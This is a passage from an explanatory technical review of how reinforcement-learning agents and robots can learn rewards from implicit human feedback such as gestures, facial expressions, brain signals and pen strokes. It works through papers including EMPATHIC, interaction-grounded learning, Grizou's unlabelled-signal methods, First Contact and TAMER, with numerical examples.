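Each agent had three runs of 15 episodes. The agent with gestures needed about as many key presses as the baseline, and about half as many as the agent without gestures. It also took fewer steps than the agent without gestures in two of the three runs.

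Such a small test shows little more than that the set-up works. It seems to have involved one user, who, as Alonso acknowledges, may have become better at giving feedback along the way. The comparison is also lopsided, because an agent that can't observe the object can't know which grip to use. Almost any relevant signal would help it, and a key labelled "right grip" might have worked as well as a thumb gesture.

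A designer could instead make the thumb gesture part of the reward, but would then have to decide how long each gesture counts. Alonso's agents observe the scene ten times a second. If each observation of a lowered thumb gave a reward of −1, holding the thumb down for three seconds would give the agent a total of −30, and trainers who held the gesture longer would punish the agent more harshly.

### Reactions from people who are not teaching

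In these studies, people knew they were training something. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to use the reactions people have anyway. EMPATHIC first learns to map reactions to rewards in a task where the rewards are known, then uses that mapping to infer unknown rewards.

For the first stage, 17 people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a small grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. It switched at random between seeking each of these, which gave the observers plenty to react to. To make the observers care, the researchers tied their pay to the taxi's earnings and added or removed poker chips after each of the three episodes. They told the observers only that their reactions were being recorded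 for research.

Before training a decoder, the six researchers tested whether they could infer rewards from facial expressions themselves. They watched the observers' faces beside a version of the game that hid the objects' identities, then ranked the three types of object by reward. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guesses. A ranking of three objects with one adjacent pair swapped scores 0.33. The six averaged 0.21, and only one of them, at 0.57, did significantly better than chance. The faces evidently contained some information, but most of the researchers couldn't extract much of it.

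Smiles were common but did not reliably indicate either good or bad events, which contradicts the assumption in several earlier systems that a smile is praise. Nods were more common after good events and frowns after bad ones, and both typically began about 1.5 seconds after the event.

The decoder is a neural network that receives measurements of facial muscles and head movement from a short period after each event. It outputs a probability for each of the three possible rewards, +6, −1 and −5. It doesn't receive the taxi's position or action, so that it can also work on other tasks.

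One reading of a face is weak evidence, so the program combines many of them with Bayes' rule. There are six ways to match three rewards to three types of object, and the program starts by considering them equally likely. Suppose the taxi hits an object of type A, and the decoder gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for +6, −1 and −5. It then hits one of type B, and the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The program multiplies each possibility by the matching probability and rescales:

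| Rewards for A, B and C | After A | After A and B |
|---|---|---|
| +6, −1, −5 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| +6, −5, −1 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| −1, +6, −5 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| −1, −5, +6 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| −5, +6, −1 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| −5, −1, +6 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

After two facial expressions, the most likely reward function has a probability of only 0.36, but that probability will rise if later expressions support it. EMPATHIC thus turns expressions into a reward function for the whole task, which the agent can use to plan.

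In the first of three tests of the mapping, Cui and colleagues held back one episode from each observer and had the decoder use it to rank the objects. The decoder's rankings were significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024). It had been trained partly on two of the researchers' notes about the observers' gestures, but it also beat chance without those notes (p = 0.0207).

In the second, live test, ten new people watched a taxi that updated its estimate of the rewards from their faces and changed its driving accordingly. The taxi earned more than one that moved at random in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven its final best estimate of the rewards was one that leads to the best driving. Because the pandemic had closed the laboratory, the observers were unpaid friends of the researchers who watched from home without practising the game, which probably made their reactions less useful.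 On the other hand, the agent already knew the three reward values and only had to match them to objects, which left six possible reward functions, far fewer than in most real tasks.

For the third test, 14 of the original observers watched a robot arm sort cans for recycling. The researchers averaged the decoder's scores for each of eight prepared motions across everyone who had watched it. Ranking the motions by average score gave an order that agreed fairly well with the true one (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). This is good evidence that some of the mapping carries over to a different task. However, the result required combining scores from a group of viewers, and the robot did not learn from the scores.

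The decoder also needs clear-cut events. When the researchers trained networks to judge from the face how good each action was, the networks memorised the training data and failed on new data. This is probably because a face hardly changes from one step to the next, while the quality of the action can change completely.

### Rewards from brain signals

A face can hide an opinion, and some people can't move their faces or hands freely. Researchers have therefore tried to decode approval from the brain. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, uses error-related potentials, changes in the brain's electrical activity that occur when someone notices a mistake. Electrodes on the scalp can pick them up. A neural network learns from labelled recordings to estimate p, the probability that a recording contains such a response, and the program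 computes

r = 1 − p

If p is 0.8, the reward is 0.2. The program adds this to rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions, so the brain signal here is part of the reward.

A simulated robot arm then learned to move a can past several obstacles. Late in training, it succeeded 39% of the time with the brain-based reward, 54% with a detailed hand-written reward, and never with only the task rewards and collision penalties. Kim calls the brain-based and hand-written rewards comparable, which is generous, although success varied so much between runs that the size of the gap is uncertain. The decoder was right about 70% to 90% of the time for most people, and training did not seem to need higher accuracy.

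During training, the program replayed brain recordings from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched another robot, so the recordings can't reflect anyone's opinion of the simulated arm's path around the obstacles. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from an error signal this noisy, but not that a live viewer would supply the signal at the right moments.

Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, use light to measure blood flow in the front of the brain. This signal is slower than electrical activity but easier to locate. Their calibration resembles the AIBO games. In one task, participants watched a robot that followed a nearly ideal policy about half the time and deviated from it by design the rest, so every action had a known label. In the other, they steered the robot themselves. They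 trained a decoder on recordings from 21 people to classify actions as optimal or not.

The researchers then tried the decoder's output in different parts of the learning algorithm, again with recordings and a simulated robot. Using it to adjust the Q values, the agent's estimates of total future reward, clearly sped up learning. Using it to choose which past experiences the agent should focus on helped a little. Adding it to the reward had little or no effect. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, the benefit from adjusting the Q values shrank, which suggests that it came from the brain signal.

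Different starting points may explain why this result seems to conflict with Kim's. Kim's robot never succeeded late in training without extra guidance, so a hint at every step could help a lot. Santaniello and colleagues chose an algorithm because it was known to succeed at the task, so a small change to its reward may have been unable to improve it further. They also point out that their labels may not match what participants thought. If someone disliked a move that the ideal policy would have made, calibration trained the decoder to classify that person's disapproval as approval.

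### Language models that interpret gestures and comments

Calibration covers only the kinds of reaction that occurred during it. Models trained on large amounts of text and images might recognise a gesture the user has just made up. *GestureGPT* (2023) uses fixed rules to describe the hand in words, such as which fingers are bent and which way the palm faces, and a language model then infers what the user wants.

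A newer system, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Gestura*, gives the video directly to a model that handles both images and text, along with the positions of 21 points on the hand. The researchers trained the model to describe the movement first, then compare it with familiar gestures, and only then settle on an intention. Its accuracy depends heavily on the camera and on whether the gestures are new to it:

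| Camera | Familiar gestures: Gestura / GestureGPT | New gestures: Gestura / GestureGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the user | 84.73% / 72.08% | 64.14% / 44.46% |
| Worn by the user | 66.14% / 40.07% | 21.71% / 17.38% |

Gestures are easier to read when the robot faces its trainer. Even then, the system misreads more than a third of new gestures, the kind that free-form input is meant to allow.

Gestura outputs an intention, such as beckoning, not a reward. To train an agent with it, a designer would have to add a rule that assigns each intention a reward value. That is simple for a thumbs-up, but a beckoning hand might mean "well done, come here" or "you've stopped too far away". The reward would also arrive late. The model takes 1.6 seconds to process a gesture, compared with 227 for GestureGPT, but the whole response took 7.83 seconds on a real device. An agent that acts ten times a second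 would take 78 actions in that time, so it would need a record of what it was doing when the gesture began.

Language models can also interpret people's comments about a robot's own gestures. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback using LLMs* (Lee, Salim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 writes code that makes Pepper, a humanoid robot, gesture as it speaks. Over five rounds, 250 people watched videos of the gestures online and gave feedback through written remarks and ratings of how expressive, relevant and fluid the movements were.

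The researchers used this feedback in two ways. They turned average ratings into pairs of better and worse gestures, then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the better item in each pair without training a separate reward model. They also used a language model to summarise the written comments and added the summaries to the prompt for the next round. Neither method converts a human gesture into a reward.

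Ratings in the last round were significantly higher than in the first on all three measures. The relevance of encouraging gestures, for example, rose from 2.00 to 2.78 out of 5. Most of the gain came from the prompts, which contained the summaries along with the model's earlier gestures. Without them, the trained model used the same four or five gestures for everything. But the model also overgeneralized from the comments, and almost stopped moving the robot's arms after some viewers objected to certain arm movements.

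## Can an agent learn what a signal means without labelled examples?

The decoders for the AIBO owners' praise and the taxi watchers' faces learned from labelled reactions, but a new user's own gestures come without labels. Grizou (2019), in *The Open Vault Challenge*, describes the circular problem this creates. The machine has to decode the signals to find out what the person wants, but training a decoder requires knowing what the person wanted when they made each signal.

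More data doesn't necessarily help an agent learn what a signal means. Suppose a robot can set a cup down to the left or right of its user, who raises a hand whenever the cup goes left and taps the table whenever it goes right. The user may want the cup on the right and tap to approve, or want it on the left and raise a hand to approve. Both explanations fit every reaction the robot will ever see, but they imply opposite actions.

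Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* that this ambiguity is general. For any task in which each action is either right or wrong, there is a mirror-image task in which the right and wrong actions are swapped, and so are the meanings of the reactions. The agent receives the same data in both, so it needs some further fact to tell the two tasks apart. The methods below differ mainly in where that fact comes from.

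### Treating the rarer reaction as approval

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* relies on random behaviour usually being wrong. In each round, the agent sees a situation x, chooses one of K actions and receives a feedback vector y, but never sees the reward r. Rounds are independent, so an action can't affect later situations, and the agent tries to get each action right rather than maximise a long-run total. If the reward were visible, this would be a contextual bandit problem.

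The method makes three assumptions:

- The feedback carries information about the hidden reward.
- Given the reward, the feedback doesn't depend on the situation or the action.
- Random actions seldom earn a reward.

The agent learns a policy π and a reward decoder ψ together. The decoder turns each feedback vector into a number between 0 and 1. If training only maximised the average decoded reward, the best decoder would be one that outputs 1 for everything. The method therefore maximises the advantage over a policy that acts at random:

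L(π, ψ) = V(π, ψ) − V(π_random, ψ)

Here V(π, ψ) is the average decoded reward when the agent follows π. Under the second assumption, this works out as

L(π, ψ) = [V(π) − V(π_random)] × [ψ₁ − ψ₀]

where V(π) is the true success rate of the policy, and ψ₁ and ψ₀ are the decoder's average outputs after right and wrong actions. The agent can't calculate either bracket, but it can estimate their product. The trouble is that a product of two negative numbers is positive. A policy that does worse than chance gets a good score if the decoder mistakes criticism for praise, which is the same ambiguity as with the cup.

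Suppose a robot is putting away kitchen items, each of which belongs on one of ten shelves. The user taps the table after a correct placement and raises a hand after a wrong one, but the robot doesn't know what either reaction means. A random placement is right one time in ten.

| How the decoder reads a tap | Best policy under that reading | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As approval | Every item on its own shelf | (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9 |
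| As disapproval | Every item on a wrong shelf | (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1 |
| Same output for both reactions | Any | 0 |

The correct reading scores much higher. In 1,000 random placements, the robot sees about 100 taps and 900 raised hands, so in effect it takes the rarer reaction as approval. The correct reading still scores higher if the user makes some mistakes. If they tap after 80% of correct placements and 20% of wrong ones, the scores fall to 0.54 for the correct reading and 0.06 for the other, and taps are still the rarer reaction at 26%.

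Now suppose nine shelves are fine for each item and only one is forbidden. Random placements succeed 90% of the time. With consistent reactions, the correct reading scores (1 − 0.9) × 1 = 0.1, while the swapped reading scores (0 − 0.9) × (−1) = 0.9. The robot therefore takes the rare raised hand as praise and learns to put every item on its forbidden shelf, and more data makes this mistake more certain.

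The threshold in this example is a success rate of one half. With two actions, one of them right, random choice succeeds half the time and the two readings tie, so the method can't solve the cup example. A designer who knows that random actions usually succeed can reverse the rule, which Xie and colleagues explicitly allow. But someone has to know which case applies, and for many household jobs it isn't obvious. For example, most ways of carrying a cup are acceptable when it is empty but not when it is full.

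The rule depends on the success rate of random actions. Once the robot places 95% of items correctly, taps are the most common reaction, and applying the rule to those rounds would reverse a correct decoder. The robot therefore has to spend some time acting at random, which is harmless when it is guessing a number but risks breakages when it is handling crockery.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

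The learning algorithm, E2G, alternates between exploring and using what it has learned. In an exploration round, the agent acts at random and stores the situation, the action and the feedback. It then searches for the policy and decoder with the highest score on all the stored rounds, and follows that policy for a while before exploring again.

The agent can use the stored rounds to evaluate any policy, even though they contain only random actions. With ten shelves, a policy agrees with the random choice in about one round in ten, so the agent counts each of those rounds ten times. For the correct policy and decoder, about 100 of the 1,000 random placements agree with the policy, and the user taps after all of them. The estimated decoded reward is 10 × 100 / 1,000 = 1. Subtracting the average decoded reward over all placements, 0.1, gives the score of 0.9.

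The agent first explores at random, because with little data the swapped solution can score higher by luck. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the guarantee requires 2K²/η² random rounds, where η is the correct solution's score minus the random success rate. In the ten-shelf example, η is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which gives about 310 rounds. With the user who reacts correctly 80% of the time, η drops to 0.44 and the agent needs about 1,030 rounds. If η were 0.1, it would need 20,000, far more than most people would be willing to complete.

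After that, the guarantee is that, with high probability, the total reward the agent loses over T rounds compared with the best policy grows no faster than about T to the power 2/3. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly, since halving its bound takes eight times as many rounds.

The guarantee assumes that the program finds the best-scoring pair, but in practice the search often settled on the swapped one. To guard against this, the researchers made the program restart training if the score stays too low, and reverse the decoder if the decoder reads more than half of the reactions to random actions as approval.

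One experiment tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The agent saw a digit and guessed which it was. The feedback was another image, a handwritten 1 after a correct guess and a handwritten 0 after a wrong one. After 60,000 random guesses, the agent named 82% of digits correctly. A similar agent that received the true reward reached 86%, and a classifier trained on the correct answers reached 91%. Hiding the reward therefore lowered accuracy only slightly, but the feedback was designed to satisfy all three assumptions, and no person produced any of it.

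An alternative is to group the reactions by appearance and then work out which group means approval. This would have been enough for the zeros and ones, but not if the feedback were always a 3 after a correct guess and a random other digit after a wrong one. When the agent guesses at random, every digit appears in 10% of the feedback, so the images alone don't show that the 3 means approval. The joint method can still identify the 3, because an agent that always guesses correctly sees a 3 every time, for a score of 0.9. If the decoder treated the 7 as approval instead, the agent could score at most about 0.01, by guessing wrong every time and seeing a 7 one time in nine.

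### Reactions that depend on the action

People rarely react the same way to every success. Someone's eyes may follow an item to whichever shelf the robot chooses, and when someone judges whether a displayed number is correct, their brain also responds to the number itself. The original method can fail completely when reactions vary like this.

To see why, suppose that items 1 to 10 belong on shelves 1 to 10, and that the feedback is a number. After a wrong placement it is the number of the shelf the robot chose. After a correct one it is the next number up, with 1 following 10. If the robot puts everything in the right place, each number appears equally often. The same is true if it acts at random, so the correct policy scores 0 with any decoder. But if the robot puts everything on shelf 1, the feedback is 1 in nine cases out of ten. With a decoder that reads 1 as approval, this useless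 policy scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. (Xie and colleagues print 0.9 in their version of the example because they treat the constant choice as always right, but the conclusion is the same.)

Their repair is to learn a separate decoder for each action. For shelf 1, the program looks only at placements on shelf 1. It trains a predictor f, which receives the situation, and a decoder ψ, which receives the reaction, to maximise

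E[f(x) ψ(y)] − E[f(x)] E[ψ(y)]

This is their covariance, which is large when the two outputs rise and fall together. The method assumes that once the action is fixed, the situation affects the reaction only through the reward. Anything that f and ψ have in common must then come from the reward.

Of 100 random placements on shelf 1, about 10 involve item 1 and produce the feedback 2, while the other 90 produce the feedback 1. If f outputs 1 for item 1 and ψ outputs 1 for the feedback 2, with zeros otherwise, the covariance is 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09. If both outputs are reversed, it is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9, which is also 0.09. This again leaves it unclear which version is correct, so the program checks each decoder separately. A random item is seldom right for shelf 1, so a decoder that classifies 90% of the feedback as approval must be the wrong way round, and the program reverses it. The program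 then trains the policy on the decoded rewards as if they were real ones.

This approach requires more data and more knowledge from the designer, who has to know whether each action is right more than half the time or less than half the time under some known way of behaving. The amount of data the guarantee requires grows with the cube of the number of actions, so doubling the number of shelves could mean eight times as many placements.

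The tests were again simulations. In 271 classification datasets, the feedback consisted of the agent's answer and whether it was correct, but the agent didn't know how to read it:

| Method | All 271 datasets | The 83 largest |
|---|---|---|
| True reward visible | 58% | 58% |
| Separate decoder for each action | 36% | 50% |
| Original method | 16% | 12% |
| Always the same answer | 25% | 23% |

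The original method did worse than giving the same answer every time. The new method came close to the agent with the true reward, but only on the datasets with at least 70,000 examples.

The researchers also simulated a person in a brain scanner who thinks of 7, 8 or 9 while the agent tries to guess the number. The feedback mixed the brain's response to the number on the screen with the person's judgement of whether that number was correct. The original method stayed at chance, about 33%. The new one reached 89% with little noise in the feedback and 64% with the most noise they tried. The simulator drew on real brain recordings, but the study doesn't show that a real person's brain signals would mix this way.

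A path drawn around a laptop breaks even this weaker assumption, but the decoder in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* also takes the situation as an input. All these methods assume that people's habits stay the same over many rounds, but trainers tend to give less feedback over time.

### Testing each possible task for consistency

If the designer can list the tasks a person might have in mind, the agent doesn't have to assume how often random actions succeed. Grizou demonstrates this with a vault that opens with a four-digit code. The screen colours some digits yellow and the others grey, and the user presses an unlabelled button to report the colour of the digit they are thinking of. Only the user knows which buttons mean yellow and which mean grey.

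The program considers each possible digit in turn. If the user were thinking of that digit, its colour in each round would show what they meant by each press. For the right digit, every button keeps a single meaning. For most wrong digits, the same button soon seems to mean yellow in one round and grey in another. Suppose the user presses A, B, A and B in four rounds:

| Digit | Colours in rounds 1 to 4 | What A would mean | What B would mean |
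|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yellow, grey, yellow, grey | yellow both times | grey both times |
| 5 | yellow, yellow, grey, grey | yellow, then grey | yellow, then grey |
| 8 | grey, yellow, grey, yellow | grey both times | yellow both times |

The presses rule out 5 but not 8, because 3 and 8 have had opposite colours in every round. This is the good–bad swap again, but here the program can remove it by giving 3 and 8 the same colour. If both are yellow in round 5 and the user presses A, A still has one meaning if the digit is 3 but two if it is 8, so the program can identify both the digit and the code.

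The same idea works for signals that never repeat exactly, such as spoken words or clicks anywhere on the screen. The program makes one copy of the recorded signals for each possible intention and labels the signals in that copy as if that intention were true. It then finds the copy in which signals with the same label are most alike and uses the classifier trained on that copy as the decoder.

In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014), Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues applied this approach to tasks that take several steps, testing it on synthetic data and real recordings of brain activity. They found that, to solve a task efficiently, the machine must account for its uncertainty about both the task and the signals when it plans its actions, much as the vault should choose colours that separate the remaining digits. *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (2025) is a more recent paper on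 this problem and concerns recovering what someone has in mind from unlabelled brain signals.

When each candidate task has its own reward function, the agent uses the winning task's function as its reward. Cui and colleagues' taxi agent also chose among a few possible reward functions, but here the agent learns the decoder while it chooses.

The weak point of the method in Grizou's thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, is that it assumes a limited set of candidate tasks that includes the right one. A four-digit code fits this assumption well because each digit has only ten possibilities. The ways someone might want a cup carried are much harder to list, and if the right one is missing, the program will still choose whichever wrong one looks most consistent. Consistency can't settle the original cup example either, because "left" and "right" are exact opposites and the robot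 has no third action that would tell them apart.

### Using a known reward to interpret gestures

An agent can use a reward it already understands to work out what other signals mean. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions*, a teacher makes gestures that stand for actions, such as pointing left for "move left". The robot knows these are instructions but not which action each one means. It learns the task from a hand-written reward, from the teacher's approval and disapproval, or from both.

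The robot keeps one set of preferences over actions for each situation and another for each gesture. Suppose it sees a gesture, moves left and receives praise. It then increases its preference for moving left by the same amount in both the situation's set and the gesture's set. When the gesture later appears in a situation the robot hasn't mastered, the robot can use what it learned about the gesture elsewhere. It follows whichever set favours one action more clearly.

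Learning what gestures mean saves work when many situations call for the same action. With 100 situations, eight actions and eight gestures, a robot without gestures has to learn 100 × 8 = 800 preferences. With gestures, it has to learn only 8 × 8 = 64 and remember which gesture goes with each situation. In a simulated maze with an ideal teacher, 99% of training sessions needed at most 39 steps with gestures and approval, compared with 393 with approval alone. The largest number of signals the teacher had to give fell from 568 to 227.

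Gestures could slow learning when the maze had several equally good routes and the robot learned only from the hand-written reward. The teacher might point north where the robot had found that going east worked just as well, and the robot would conclude that the gesture meant "east". When the teacher gave gestures in only half of the situations, learning took up to about 67,000 steps, compared with 25,000 with no gestures at all. When the maze had only one best route, gestures never slowed the robot down. Adding the teacher's approval and disapproval also prevented the slowdown, because the robot could then learn which route the teacher preferred as well as which routes worked.

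The researchers also tried the method on a real robot that sorted objects, using nods as a reward of +1 and head shakes as −1. In the harder version of the task, training took 31 minutes on average with gestures and 67 without, and the robot without gestures had not fully learned the task after an hour. Each method had only four sessions, and the first author was the teacher. The robot recognised only a fixed set of hand positions, so the teacher could choose what each gesture meant but couldn't invent new ones.

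In *Communicative Learning with Natural Gestures for Embodied Navigation Agents with Human-in-the-Scene*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) placed fewer limits on the gestures. Volunteers wearing virtual-reality headsets stood in simulated rooms and directed an agent towards an object using any gestures they liked. Sensors recorded their bodies and hands as sequences of 95 measurements. The agent's policy takes these recordings as input, along with its camera images and the name of the object.

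The reward is entirely hand-written. The agent earns 1 for stopping near the object with the object in view, and loses 0.001 for each step, 0.005 for each collision and 0.01 for stopping in the wrong place. As in face valuing, the agent learns what a human signal means only to the extent that responding to it earns more reward.

The researchers compared two kinds of gesture in rooms the agent had not seen before. Referencing gestures showed where the object was. Intervention gestures were recordings of someone warning the agent, and the program played one whenever the agent faced more than 90° away from the object.

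| Input | Success at the first stop | Success with unlimited stops |
|---|---|---|
| No gestures | 8.9% | 40.4% |
| Referencing gestures | 14.3% | 38.0% |
| Intervention gestures | 26.3% | 68.7% |

The agent clearly learned to use the warnings, although nobody had told it what they meant. But the program used the object's true position to time them, so they were more prompt and reliable than a person's would be, and the agent had only ten recordings to recognise. The evidence for referencing gestures, which varied much more, is weaker. On average they helped at the first stop, though not in living rooms, and their advantage disappeared when the agent could stop any number of times.

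A method that needs a working reward to interpret gestures has to get that reward from another source. A few nods and head shakes with known meanings could provide it, and the method could then make a much larger set of gestures usable.

### Rewarding commands that have clear effects

*First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) considers an interface that turns someone's movements into actions, such as a program that steers a cursor by hand gestures. Its method uses neither a reward nor a list of tasks. It is based on the idea that people give more orderly commands when an interface makes sense to them. A confused person tries one gesture after another to see what works.

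They measure this with mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If x is the command, s the situation before it and s′ the situation after it, the score is

I(x; (s, s′)) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′)

H(x), the entropy of the commands, measures how unpredictable they are. H(x | s, s′) measures how unpredictable they remain to someone who has seen what happened. Suppose a user makes four gestures equally often, so H(x) is 2 bits. If each gesture moves the cursor in a different direction, an observer can tell from the movement which gesture the user made, and the score is 2 bits. If the movement only narrows it down to two equally likely gestures, the score is 1 bit. If the interface ignores the user, the score is 0.

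One part of the score measures how much the commands affect what happens next, and the other measures how closely they follow from the current situation. The second part matters because someone using a keyboard with scrambled keys could in principle type anything, but would keep pressing the wrong keys.

Training starts with a random interface. The user attempts whatever they want to do for ten episodes while the program records their commands and the effects. A neural network estimates the score by learning to tell real pairs of commands and effects from mismatched ones. The program treats this score as the interface's reward, without decoding whether the user is pleased. It then uses the results so far to choose another interface and repeats the process.

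Reddy and colleagues first checked the score against data from earlier studies in which people typed, played games and controlled simulated robots. Across five tasks, the rank correlation between the score and the true reward averaged 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. In every task, the interface with the highest score also had the highest true reward.

One task initially gave a strongly negative correlation with the true rewards. An assistant helped people play Lunar Lander by overriding commands that would have caused a crash, so a command had little effect on the next moment but more on how the episode ended. The correlation became positive when the researchers compared each command with the final situation instead. They noticed the problem because they had the true rewards, which the method is meant to work without. A designer who lacked them would have to know in advance how soon a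 command should take effect.

Twelve people then moved a cursor to targets with a mouse whose directions the program had rotated by a random angle. In less than half an hour, the program found interfaces that brought people to their targets much faster than random rotations did. For most people, it settled on either a normal mouse or one that moved the cursor in exactly the opposite direction. An inverted mouse can score well because its effects are just as predictable. This reversal is less serious here than in a reward decoder. A user can see the cursor going the wrong way and learn to push in the other direction, but an agent that has mistaken criticism for praise will keep doing what the user dislikes.

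In the only test with hand gestures, the first author played Lunar Lander by changing the distances between thumb and fingertips in front of a webcam. After 200 episodes, this expert user could avoid most crashes and occasionally land. Touching the index finger to the thumb fired the right thruster, and touching the ring finger to the thumb fired the left thruster and the main engine together. The interface had eight adjustable numbers, the most in any of the experiments. With many more, the search method would have taken too much of the user's time.

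## How much does the choice of scoring rule change the reward?

Once an agent can recognize a stroke as approval, someone still has to decide how much reward to give it. Suppose Ana and Ben each watch three clips of a robot carrying a cup past a laptop, and draw an upward stroke on a tablet after the cup has passed. Both draw longer strokes for clips they like better, but they haven't agreed on a scale. A stroke's delay is the time between the cup passing the laptop and the pen touching the tablet.

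| Clip | Ana's stroke: length, speed, delay | Ben's stroke: length, speed, delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13 cm, 10 cm/s, 0.4 s | 1 cm, 4 cm/s, 1.0 s |
| B | 11 cm, 12 cm/s, 0.5 s | 2 cm, 4 cm/s, 0.9 s |
| C | 3 cm, 30 cm/s, 0.3 s | 3 cm, 5 cm/s, 1.1 s |

A program could use the length of each stroke in centimetres as the reward. It could normalise the lengths by subtracting each person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. It could keep only the order, giving 1 to a person's favourite clip, 0.5 to the next and 0 to the last. Or it could count every stroke over 2.5 centimetres as good (1) and the rest as bad (0).

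| Scoring rule | Ana: A / B / C | Ben: A / B / C | Average: A / B / C | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw length | 13 / 11 / 3 | 1 / 2 / 3 | 7 / 6.5 / 3 | A |
| Normalised per person | 0.93 / 0.46 / −1.39 | −1.22 / 0 / 1.22 | −0.15 / 0.23 / −0.08 | B |
| Rank only | 1 / 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 | None |
| Good or bad | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 1 | C |

Ana and Ben put the clips in opposite orders, and each scoring rule gives a different result. Raw length gives Ana more influence, because her strokes vary by 10 centimetres and Ben's by only 2. Normalising gives them equal influence, and B wins because Ana likes it nearly as much as A. With ranks, their preferences cancel out exactly and the clips tie. C wins under the threshold because it is the only clip for which both people drew a long enough stroke, but with a threshold of 5 centimetres it would come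 last.

The scoring rule matters even with one trainer, because the agent adds up its rewards. If one policy produces an A and a C while another produces two Bs, the second policy scores higher on Ana's raw lengths, 22 to 16, but the two tie on her ranks. Subtracting an average can also change what the agent learns. If every step earns a positive reward, the agent gains by prolonging the episode, but if rewards are negative, it can do better by finishing early.

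Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) learned rewards on a very different scale from the true ones without harming the policy. The scale can still disturb the training of a neural network, so Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) regularly rescaled their learned rewards in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

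### Correcting for personal scales

Ana's long strokes may show that she cares more than Ben, or only that she draws with her whole arm. Normalising assumes the difference is just a habit. Researchers who collect ratings of AI output often make the same assumption. *QoNext* (2025) normalised 15,768 ratings of language-model answers this way, and *TangoFlux* (2024) did the same with ratings of generated audio. *TangoFlux* found that differences between annotators could still add noise, so it also ranked the systems, but it noted that ranks hide how far apart the systems are.

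*ReasonEdit* (2026) uses percentiles instead, because scores from 1 to 5 take only a few values and don't follow a bell curve. A score's percentile is the share of that person's scores that are at or below it. Ana's 11-centimetre stroke and Ben's 2-centimetre stroke both have a percentile of two thirds, so percentiles would produce the same three-way tie as ranks.

None of these corrections resolves a real disagreement. *PEBS* (2026) warns that a reward model trained on pooled ratings fits an average rater who matches no actual person. Similarly, the normalised rewards here select B, which is neither Ana's favourite nor Ben's. The paper's remedy builds on partial pooling, a statistical method that estimates each person's scale but pulls the estimate towards the group's when that person has given few ratings. Partial pooling would help here because three strokes are too few to establish anyone's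 average.

Normalising can also discard an annotator's judgement of whether the clips were good or bad overall. If Ben thought all three clips were terrible and C the least terrible, C would still get 1.22. A fixed reference point, such as the green band that marked success for Cabi and colleagues' annotators, prevents this.

### Scoring the shape of a stroke

A program can also score how the trainer's hand moved. Speed is the distance the pen covers per second, pressure comes from a sensor in the pen or tablet, and smoothness measures how little the direction or speed changes. The three clips average 7, 8 and 17.5 when scored by speed, so C gets by far the highest reward. But Ana drew her fast, short flick for the clip she liked least, perhaps out of impatience. A smoothness rule would give lower rewards to a trainer whose hand shakes, whatever that trainer thought of the robot.

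Xie, Hachiya and Sugiyama (2012), in *Artist Agent*, wrote a smoothness reward for a simulated brush that learns sumi-e, a style of ink painting. No trainer reacts to the brush. The program scores each of its movements with

R = (1 + (|κ₁| + |κ₂|) / 2) / (0.5 E_location + 0.5 E_posture)

The κ terms measure how sharply the shape bends at the brush and just ahead of it, so the reward is higher at sharp bends. E_location grows when the brush points away from the shape's centre line or crosses the shape's edge. E_posture grows when the brush's direction, heading or distance from the centre line changes between movements. The reward is zero if the brush gets stuck or goes back over painted areas.

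The researchers chose every term and weight, and some of the details have odd effects. They measure the change in a quantity x, such as the brush's angle to the centre line, as

Δx = (x_t − x_{t−1})² / (|x_t| + |x_{t−1}|)²

If the angle goes from 10° to 12°, Δx is 4/484, or about 0.008. If it changes by the same 2° from −1° to 1°, Δx is 4/4, or 1. The formula therefore penalises a 2° change around the correct direction about 120 times as heavily as the same change around a tilt of 11°. It's hard to see why a painter would want this difference, though the strokes still improved with training.

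A designer who fixes a rule for scoring a trainer's strokes, such as "faster means better", is also writing a reward function by hand, because the rule contains the designer's judgement about what deserves reward. A trainer who knows the rule still decides which behaviour gets a fast stroke, but then the tablet works like a slider and the input is no longer free-form. If the trainer doesn't know the rule, the reward depends on the designer's guess about what speed means. Austermann and Yamada avoided guessing what a short or long touch meant by learning it from each user's own reactions.

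### Crediting late reactions to the right step

If Ana and Ben react while the robot is moving, their strokes arrive after the moment they are judging. Knox and Stone handle this in TAMER by giving each recent step a credit, the probability that the reaction was about that step. If f(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, a step that began b seconds before the reaction and ended a seconds before it receives

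c = ∫ f(x) dx, from a to b

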